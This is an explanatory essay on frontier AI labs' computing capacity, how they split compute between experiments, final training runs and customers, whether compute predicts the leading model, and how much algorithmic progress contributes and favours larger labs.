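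MMLU-Pro is a favorable benchmark for arguing that compute matters most, because models already score close to its ceiling after pretraining and later training can raise their scores only slightly. On math and instruction following, models start well below the ceiling, which leaves later training more room to improve them.

Most models score below their ceiling, and scores vary widely among models trained with similar compute. A pretrained model sometimes scores lower than another that used less compute. Zhang and colleagues also reduced the six benchmarks to three factors that account for about 95% of the variation in scores, and only one of them clearly rises with compute.

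## How much computing power do the leading labs have, and what do they use it for?

A lab's compute capacity is all the AI chips it can use to train models, run the experiments that come before a large training run, and serve finished models to customers. Training one model takes up only part of this capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the capacity of five American labs at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents.

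| Lab | Median estimate | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own figures for electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips, minus other uses |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips, minus other uses |
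| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Two data centers in Memphis |

SpaceXAI is Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had the most compute. Epoch AI writes that Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind OpenAI", which is a little stronger than its own ranges support. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, there is roughly a 90% chance that OpenAI had any more compute than Anthropic.

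### How Epoch makes the estimates

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its capacity over time. Its data centers drew about 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to turn power into chips:

1. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch assumes that the chips it added each year match the mix that Nvidia had recently sold.
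2. Epoch divides the added power among those chip types, allowing for the electricity that the rest of each server uses.
3. It converts each chip to H100-equivalents by its peak speed on paper.

Newer chips do more with the same electricity, so OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years while its electricity use grew about tenfold. As a check, Epoch divided the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025 by rental prices and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents, very close to its first estimate.

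The estimate for Anthropic is based on weaker evidence, an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. According to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026), OpenAI was presenting its compute to investors as an advantage over Anthropic, so it had a reason to guess low. Epoch gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It assumes that about half of this power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 750 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 980 for Anthropic's other chips.

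Anthropic's spending suggests a lower figure. Its reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, 42% of OpenAI's, and 42% of OpenAI's capacity would be about 730,000 H100-equivalents. But Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 by itself. Anthropic probably also used a site in Mississippi with another 200,000, and it rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere. The memo's figure therefore looks more accurate than the estimate from spending. That estimate could be too low because much of Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in the year, and because Amazon's and Google's own chips are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's.

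### Owning compute and using it

At the end of 2025 Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, nearly three times what OpenAI used, but it is unclear whether DeepMind had more than OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents some of it to outside companies and uses some to run Gemini for business customers. Epoch counts the Gemini portion as DeepMind's. DeepMind shares the other half with Google's internal systems, such as content recommendation. Google has not published how either half is divided, so Epoch has to guess.

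Meta has the same problem. It owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, but outside analysts thought that in mid-2025 about half of its compute ran the systems that select posts and ads. Later that year, Mark Zuckerberg promised the company's new AI lab "industry-leading levels of compute", and Meta began renting more from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. It is unclear how far the split between the lab and those systems had shifted by December.

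OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. A cloud company buys the chips, finds the building and the electricity, and charges the lab for capacity over several years. In April 2026, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over a decade for up to 5 GW of capacity. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year and had signed about $321.4 billion in leases that had not yet started. The owners borrow against the lab's promise to pay, so a lab can use far more hardware than it could afford to buy.

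One drawback of renting is that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all compete with Anthropic, which has warned investors that they could put their own needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Renting at short notice is also expensive. Short-term commitments accounted for $5 billion of Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute and infrastructure bill in the third quarter of 2026, and cost much more than multi-year contracts for similar compute (TMTPost, 2026, *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*). Anthropic attributed its operating loss that quarter mainly to these commitments (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It hopes to replace the short-term capacity with its own data centers, although partners will run them and Anthropic will lease the chips.

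Some chips are hard to assign to a single company. When customers use Claude through Amazon's cloud, Epoch includes the compute in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for it. Epoch leaves out the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, because Microsoft bore the cost. Including that compute could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%. However, the labs may not be able to switch chips that serve cloud customers to research.

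### Spending and capacity in 2026

Anthropic spent more on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the annual rate at close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. If both growth rates continue, Anthropic's spending will rise by a third relative to OpenAI's every year.

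The gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on compute has already narrowed a great deal. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic spent about 80% of that average in the third quarter, whereas in 2025 as a whole it spent 42% as much as OpenAI. The gap in chips is probably wider than the gap in spending, because Anthropic paid a large premium for short-term capacity, some of it from SpaceX.

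Some outside forecasters expect each company to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. Epoch AI thinks this would give OpenAI the equivalent of about 7 million H100s, roughly four times its computing power a year earlier. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch's *Data Insights*, so the two companies can keep up this pace only by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

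### Experiments, final runs and customers

Before the final training run, which produces the model a lab releases, researchers train many smaller models to test changes to the design, the data or the training method. They repeat promising tests at larger scales, because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. Labs also use compute to generate training text and to train some models they never release.

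Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate what share of three companies' research compute spending went to final runs:

| Company | R&D compute spending | Period | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% |

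MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that published their research compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released about a quarter later, then estimated what the final runs had cost:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. The formula divides the run's total computation by the work one chip does in an hour, then multiplies by the hourly price. Denain and Wu assume the chips are Nvidia H800s. At 25% utilization and $2 an hour per chip, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million. Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible prices and utilization rates.

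The percentages are uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose final training run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, which is too low because the spending total still includes Hailuo research. Z.ai's total covers only compute from outside suppliers, so counting all its compute would lower its share.

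The shares also measure spending, and final runs probably make up a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can copy what works. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to test it. Still, the estimate for OpenAI would have to be wrong by a factor of five for final runs to be most of its spending.

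Serving customers takes up much of the remaining compute. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and serving in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. Anthropic devotes a larger share to research. Epoch AI, citing The Information, reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, about 60% of its cloud bill. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to R&D and less than a third went to serving customers. This split comes from a securities filing, so Anthropic would face legal risk if it misled investors about it.

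In September 2026 Anthropic also published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates that safety work used about 6% of the company's AI R&D compute in the week of July 13 to 20. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives about 12% for AI-driven research and development. The two categories may overlap, and the week may not be typical, because starting a large training run can immediately change the balance.

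### A bigger model, more experiments or more customers

The effect of doubling a lab's compute depends on how it uses the new chips. Suppose a lab uses 50% of its compute to serve customers, 45% for experiments and 5% for final training runs, which is close to what the OpenAI figures suggest, and then doubles its capacity. If all the new chips go to serving, the lab can handle three times as much use, but the model is no better. If they all go to experiments, it can run about three times as many. If they all go to final runs, the next model can have 21 times the training compute, which by the scaling formula would cut its reducible loss by about 40%. No lab would choose any of these extremes.

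Anthropic had about 32% less computing capacity than OpenAI at the end of 2025, but by a rough estimate only 18% less for research. Multiplying each company's capacity by its rough R&D share for that year gives about 870,000 H100-equivalents for OpenAI and 710,000 for Anthropic. Anthropic could have trained the larger model if it had put more of its research compute into the final run.

The regression by Mertens and colleagues also leaves out compute for experiments, so it counts any better methods those experiments produce as a developer effect or as shared progress. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which progress in methods is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, doubling the compute for experiments with the same staff would speed up progress by 37%. The exponents are assumptions, but few researchers would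 dispute that both inputs matter.

Public claims about compute rarely make these distinctions. The figure of 100,000 H100s from when Musk switched on Colossus described one cluster. OpenAI's 1.9 GW covers both research and serving. The 5 GW in Anthropic's deal with Amazon is an upper limit on future capacity for both training and running Claude. None of these numbers measures how much compute went into a particular model.

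*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that labs regularly publish how they use their compute and that independent auditors check the figures. The main aim is to slow AI development, but the disclosures would also make the labs easier to compare. The paper's sample disclosure lists customers, safeguards, capabilities research, other research and idle chips separately, but it puts experiments and final training runs in the same category.

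## Have the labs with the most computing power had the best models?

The claim that compute decides the lead can mean that the lab with the largest final training run gets the best model, or that the lab with the most total compute does, counting the chips it uses for experiments. These can be different labs. xAI did the largest known training runs of 2025, but by the end of the year it probably had the least total compute of the five leading American labs.

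The table lists the best-known attempts to take the lead through scale. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking based on people's votes between two anonymous models' answers.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Rank at release | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | First on Chatbot Arena | A few weeks |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.6 to 5.7 × 10^26 | First on Chatbot Arena, but behind smaller reasoning models in math | A few weeks |
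| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | First on the Artificial Analysis index | About a month |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | Unknown | Level with OpenAI, behind two Claude models | Under three months |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | Unknown | First on the Artificial Analysis index | About two weeks |

### xAI's record runs

Grok 3 came out five months after Musk switched on Colossus, and it was the first model whose training compute Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP. It used about 22 times as much training compute as GPT-4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released the same month as Grok 3, used only about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's rough estimate, or one-thirteenth as much as Grok 3. Anthropic told the programmer Simon Willison that Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell short of 10^26 FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025). In the regression by Mertens and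 colleagues, 13 times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 71%, but Grok 3's lead on Chatbot Arena was small and ended within weeks.

Grok 4 followed in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it cost about $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed it about a month later, in August, probably with a smaller training run, although Grok 4's was the largest on record. GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI expects that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train than Grok 4.

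xAI may also have got less out of its chips than their number suggests. The AI news site ActuIA gives a utilization of 11% for Grok training. At that rate, 100,000 chips do the work of about 28,000 running at 40%. It is unclear which Grok models the figure covers. If it applies to Grok 3 and Grok 4, Epoch's estimates for them could be several times too high, because they rely partly on the number of chips and the length of the run. Musk seems to have seen the software as a problem, since his engineers have spent six to eight months rewriting the code for training, RL and inference, as the Chinese outlet 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) reports.

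In November 2025 Musk said that the next model, Grok 5, would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4, and would be the smartest AI in the world on every measure. He planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. In April he said that Colossus 2, the company's newer data center, was training seven models at once, including one with 10 trillion parameters. By early December Grok 5 had not come out.

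### One big cluster and a smaller total

A lab's largest cluster limits how big a model it can conveniently train in a few months. Its total compute determines how many experiments it can run and how many customers it can serve. In 2024 and 2025 xAI was strong on cluster size but weak on total compute, with just over a third of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025. If OpenAI could have used all its chips for one job at 40% utilization, it could have matched the compute of Grok 4's entire training run in about eight days.

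A lab also doesn't strictly need one giant cluster. OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, explains in a talk quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* that the company trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters because no single one had enough chips. This made the work harder, since many separate systems had to be ready at the same time.

### Renting to a rival, then recovering

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. In May it agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic, which gained more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of capacity, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Musk said he was willing to lease it because xAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. He also reserved the right to take the chips back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026) calls this condition a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic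 in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*.

ActuIA puts the rent at $1.25 billion a month for 36 months, or $3.75 billion a quarter. That is more than four times the revenue of SpaceX's AI business in the first quarter of 2026, when it made roughly $800 million in revenue and lost about $2.5 billion. SpaceX has since expanded the arrangement. 新智元 reports that agreements with Anthropic cover about 325,000 Nvidia chips and that Colossus 2 now supplies Anthropic while also training Grok 5. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX also rents capacity to Google.

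The deal also shows why a correlation between compute and good models is hard to interpret, since in this case the better model came before the compute. Anthropic needed the chips because Claude had become popular. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold annual growth but saw revenue and usage grow at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter (Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026)).

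Grok then improved quickly, even though SpaceX had leased out its first data center. Its score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 38 for Grok 4.3 to 56 for Grok 4.5 in July and 61 for Grok 4.6 in August. That put Grok 4.6 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Claude Fable 5 at 62 and Claude Opus 5 at 63. Artificial Analysis (2026) described SpaceXAI as back at the frontier.

The newer chips at Colossus 2 may explain part of the recovery, but SpaceX also made other changes. It agreed to buy Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, for $60 billion, and trained Grok 4.5 alongside it (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). It used Grok 4.5 to improve the stage of Grok 4.6's training in which the model learns from sample answers, concentrating on science and programming (SiliconANGLE (2026)). Outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed without the compute figures for these models.

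The recovery did not last long. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* reports that Musk predicted in August that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models". Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* now gives Grok 4.6 a score of 31, compared with a median of 43 for models in its price range. The drop from 61 probably reflects a harder version of the index, but that alone can't explain why the model now ranks below the median. When a user asked Musk on November 10 whether Grok 4.8, then in testing, could beat Claude Opus 5.5, he said no and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece.

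### GPT-4.5 and the cost of going bigger

OpenAI aimed to train GPT-4.5 with ten times the compute of GPT-4. Estimates of what it used vary widely. Epoch AI's list of large models puts the total at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, three times GPT-4's, but Epoch marks this figure as low-precision. The number of chips implies a range of 1.2 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which includes the tenfold target.

GPT-4.5 performed at least as well as predicted by one estimate of how benchmark scores rise with compute, assuming it used ten times as much compute as GPT-4. The estimate, from tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, is based on eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months of one another and which probably differed little in efficiency.

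But GPT-4.5 was poor value for money. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for its input tokens as for GPT-4o's, and 10 times as much for its output tokens. When it came out, smaller models trained with RL to reason already beat it on math and science questions. OpenAI's o3 widened that gap in April 2025, even though GPT-4.5 had the lower pretraining loss.

OpenAI could have tried to combine the two approaches by giving GPT-4.5 the same kind of RL. Epoch AI suggests OpenAI lacked the time, compute and training tasks to do this. In RL, a model must attempt each task many times, and every attempt takes longer and costs more with a bigger model. Researchers also have to test the method on that model before they can rely on it. Meanwhile, OpenAI was under pressure from Anthropic, whose models were better at coding.

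According to Transformer, the same shortage affected labs more generally. They did not have enough chips to make pretraining much larger while also running experiments and serving customers, so they used the chips where they gained more. On this account, OpenAI moved to smaller models partly because it was short of compute.

GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 with less compute in its final training run, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 when experiments are included. It bases this on projections that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute would rise from $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

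### Google's uneven record

Google owns more AI compute than any of its rivals, but it has not consistently had the best model. Its first attempt to overtake GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, arrived nine months after GPT-4 and was only roughly as good, although it used more than twice the compute (about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, by Epoch's estimate). Google did better in 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on Chatbot Arena in March and Gemini 3 Pro led many rankings from November until OpenAI caught up in December.

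Google DeepMind fell back again in 2026. *My picture of the present in AI* judged DeepMind's models substantially worse than Anthropic's and OpenAI's at coding, machine-learning research and working as agents, and thought it possible that most of DeepMind's staff were using Anthropic's models. In August, Axios reported setbacks with Gemini and the departure of several leading researchers, including Google's chief scientist.

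Google recovered again in October, when it announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon immediately ranked first on the new version of the Artificial Analysis index, though Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI #192* that nobody outside Google could use it yet. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 and took first place.

Google is a weaker counterexample than its total compute suggests, because DeepMind gets only part of it and may have had no more than OpenAI at the end of 2025. But DeepMind very likely had more than Anthropic would have needed to match its research, and it still trailed Anthropic for most of 2026. A simple shortage of chips is therefore not a good explanation for Google's lag in those months.

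### McCandlish's disclosure

The strongest evidence against ranking labs by the compute used in their final training runs came from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who worked with Kaplan on the 2020 scaling laws. On December 4, 2026, he wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Claude. He said most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, and many took far less. 10^26 FLOP is under a quarter of Epoch's estimate for Grok 3, a model from early 2025.

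McCandlish clarified that the figure covers RL as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). As with Microsoft's phi-4, it may still leave out the training of any larger model whose outputs Anthropic used.

Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size and cost of frontier models, pointed out in reply to backslashN that McCandlish's "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeding 10^26 FLOP. He thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too. The models below that threshold would then include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5, which led the Artificial Analysis index in mid-August. If Opus 5 was below it, it used less than a quarter of the compute that Epoch estimates for Grok 3.

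Nesov had guessed, partly from Anthropic's prices, that training an Opus 4 model took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He has now halved his estimate of the hardware used. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for the original Claude Opus 4 was 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, with a likely range of 0.5 to 2 × 10^26. The disclosure makes the lower part of that range more plausible and is also a reason to distrust outside estimates for other closed models.

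Anthropic has mixed incentives here. It is preparing to go public, and investors will like the idea that it trains more efficiently than its competitors. McCandlish believes it does, though he concedes he can't see their figures. But California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26 FLOP to define a frontier model, and Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the threshold to 10^25. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers.

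Most of the early reaction on the forum LessWrong concerned regulation. backslashN called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that would control AI by monitoring large clusters, since smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than expected, so a pause in AI development could not last as long. Nesov was less alarmed because he guessed that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, so a model of that strength would still need about 10^26 FLOP.

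### The final run and everything else

Kaplan published an explanation on the same day, arguing that better algorithms have contributed so much in recent years that the compute in a training run is now a poor guide to a model's ability. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without slowing its research or exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any single run. But he calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs need so much of it for experiments and generating training data, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

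Both statements can be true, because Anthropic could train a leading model with a modest final run and still depend on an enormous amount of compute to work out how to train it. At 40% utilization, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. That is 1.4% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. All the chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could have done that much computation in less than three days.

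These cases are strong evidence against the claim that the largest final run produces the best model. Models that probably used less training compute outperformed both Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, and Anthropic has advanced the frontier with much smaller runs than either. Larger runs can still help. GPT-4.5 improved about as much as the trend predicted, and Anthropic told Willison in 2025 that its future models would be much bigger. Nesov expects Anthropic's next model to use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

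Ranking labs by total compute fits the record better, but not well. The ranking correctly puts SpaceXAI behind OpenAI and Anthropic, even when xAI had the largest training run. But it also puts OpenAI clearly ahead of Anthropic at the end of 2025, and Anthropic's models were level or better for much of 2026. Meta had more compute than SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, yet its models still trailed the leaders. Research compute would be a fairer measure, and Anthropic probably had only about 18% less of it than OpenAI. A better choice of experiments could easily make up for a gap that small.

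No lab with little compute has held the lead. Even DeepSeek, the best-known example of a lab building strong models with less compute, came close to the best American models in early 2025 without passing them. Among recent leaders, Anthropic probably had the smallest budget, and it still spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025. This suggests that a lab needs a lot of compute to compete for first place, though the evidence covers only a few companies over a few years. Having a leading model also helps a lab get more compute, because the lab can raise money and rent chips that a weaker competitor cannot use as profitably, as Anthropic did at Colossus 1.

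## How much do better algorithms contribute, and which labs benefit?

Kaplan argues that better algorithms let a lab stay at the frontier with modest training runs. Algorithms here include the model's architecture, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and how compute is split between parameters and training text. Researchers compare better algorithms with more chips using the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance.

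If a lab's old method needs 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new method needs 2.5 × 10^24, the compute-equivalent gain is 4. If the lab uses the new method with the full 10^25 FLOP, its effective compute is 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A rival with the old method would need four times as many chips, or four times as long, to match it.

The gain from a method can depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design produces a 1.1-fold gain in a run of 10^20 FLOP and a 4-fold gain in a run of 10^25 FLOP. If real methods behave like this, the same discovery is worth more to a lab with more compute.

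### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho and colleagues produced the best-known historical estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which compared hundreds of published models. They estimated that training methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, doubling roughly every eight months. That is about 4.3 orders of magnitude, while training compute grew by about seven over a similar period. Algorithms therefore contributed a little over a third of the 11.3 orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute.

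Better methods and larger budgets tended to arrive together, so it is easy to mistake the effect of one for that of the other when comparing published models. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might reduce the estimate about tenfold, to around 2,000.

Gundlach and colleagues raise a different objection, that a single number for all scales is misleading. Neil Thompson co-wrote both their paper and the one by Ho and colleagues, so the objection is partly a revision of his own earlier result.

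### Many small gains and one large one

Gundlach and colleagues trained small Transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. They tested activation functions, positional encodings, normalization, learning-rate schedules and optimizers. Most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

The gains also overlapped. The separate gains, multiplied together, implied that a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, the older architecture it replaced, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. One would expect this if several changes fix the same weakness, because the first leaves less for the second to improve. So nobody can estimate a lab's advantage by multiplying the gains reported in separate papers.

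The team did not test mixture-of-experts designs, better datasets or better tokenizers (which split text into tokens). Adding published estimates for these raises the total to about 76-fold, but the estimate by Ho and colleagues is still 290 times as large.

Accounting for scale closes most of the gap. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries a limited memory forward, while a Transformer can access every earlier token directly. To match a Transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. At a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach, it needed 29 times as much. At 2017 training budgets, it needed about 77 times as much.

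Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla's split between parameters and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| All the other changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The first two gains grow with scale, and together they make up 88% of the total. The total would have to be 6.5 times larger to reach 22,000. Better data, better tokenizers or many small unmeasured improvements could explain the gap, but if Whitfill is right, the gap doesn't exist.

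The pace of progress also depends on the model used for comparison. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers gains about 63% a year in efficiency over an LSTM, even though its developers only buy more compute and discover no new method in that time. The same series stays twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so by that comparison it gains nothing from year to year.

### Why labs with more compute gain more

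The reason is a difference in exponents:

1. For each architecture, reducible loss falls as a power of compute C. It falls as C^−a for LSTMs and as C^−b for Transformers.
2. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(b/a).
3. The gain is the ratio of the two amounts, so it grows as C^(b/a − 1). If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger, the gain keeps growing.

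The team measured b as 0.093. It calculated its figure of 63% a year by assuming that compute grows 4.1-fold a year, and together these numbers imply that b/a − 1 is about 0.35 and a is about 0.07. At those values, each tenfold increase in compute makes the switch to Transformers 2.2 times as valuable, so a lab with a thousand times the compute of a university group gained about 11 times as much from it.

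Increasing compute tenfold removes about 15% of an LSTM's reducible loss and 19% of a Transformer's, so the Transformer widened the gap between large and small developers even though both could use it. A method that helped equally at every scale would not have changed that gap. For runs of only 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all algorithmic progress over the decade amounted to perhaps a 20-fold improvement, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give.

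Large labs are also better placed to find such methods. An idea that helps only in large runs can look useless or even harmful in a small test, and a lab that can't afford a larger test will probably drop it.

Compute-equivalent gains may also undervalue some research. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with different combinations of public recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Six years of better recipes gave a compute-equivalent gain of only 3.7, compared with 12.0 for better datasets. But they think the recipes mainly helped by making it possible to use more compute. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow, and much architecture research tries to solve these problems. Labs that never train at such a scale benefit little from that work.

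Scale-dependence helps explain why small developers fall behind the frontier, but it can't explain the order of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With an exponent of 0.35, a lab with 50% more compute than its rival gets only about 15% more from the same method.

### How far to trust models with 29 million parameters

The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, training it would take about 10^17 FLOP, so the table extrapolates the trend across five orders of magnitude of compute. GPT-4 used roughly 1,600 times the compute assumed in the table.

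Over that distance, a 25% error in the gap between the two exponents, in either direction, changes the Transformer's estimated gain at 2023 budgets by nearly a factor of three. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap by this much and found that the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total on a log scale.

The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap, as they did with two optimizers, SGD and Adam. Researchers long believed that SGD, the simpler one, was much worse for training Transformers, but they later nearly closed that gap with better settings.

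Other results partly support the experiments. The Transformer exponent of 0.093 is close to the 0.092 to 0.106 that a separate team found with the same tokenizer and similar data, although Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.154 with a different tokenizer and different data. The 77-fold gain is higher than the 60-fold gain Ho and colleagues had estimated, and higher than another study's estimate of 20- to 50-fold for runs of around 10^19 FLOP.

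The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is therefore more reliable than the figure of 352. Two historical changes are too little evidence to conclude that algorithms in general favor large labs. When the team removed four later improvements to the Transformer at once, the exponent barely changed. The study also stops at 2023, before reinforcement learning for reasoning became widespread.

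### OpenAI's loss curve

The most detailed public record of more recent pretraining progress is *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of these losses, including about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability that the models assigned to the correct next token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

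Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and one year at the later rate. According to Techkoll, METR has since put the new rate at four to ten times the old one, depending on how the trend is fitted.

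With compute growing at a steady rate, scaling laws would predict a slowdown. A sudden speed-up could come from much larger training runs, from better methods, or from training data that resembles the test set more closely. Different data would separate these causes:

| Possible cause | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| More compute | Plotting loss against training FLOP puts old and new models on one curve |
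| Better methods | The new recipe beats the old one with the same data and the same compute |
| Data closer to the test | Loss falls sharply on OpenAI's code but much less on unrelated text |

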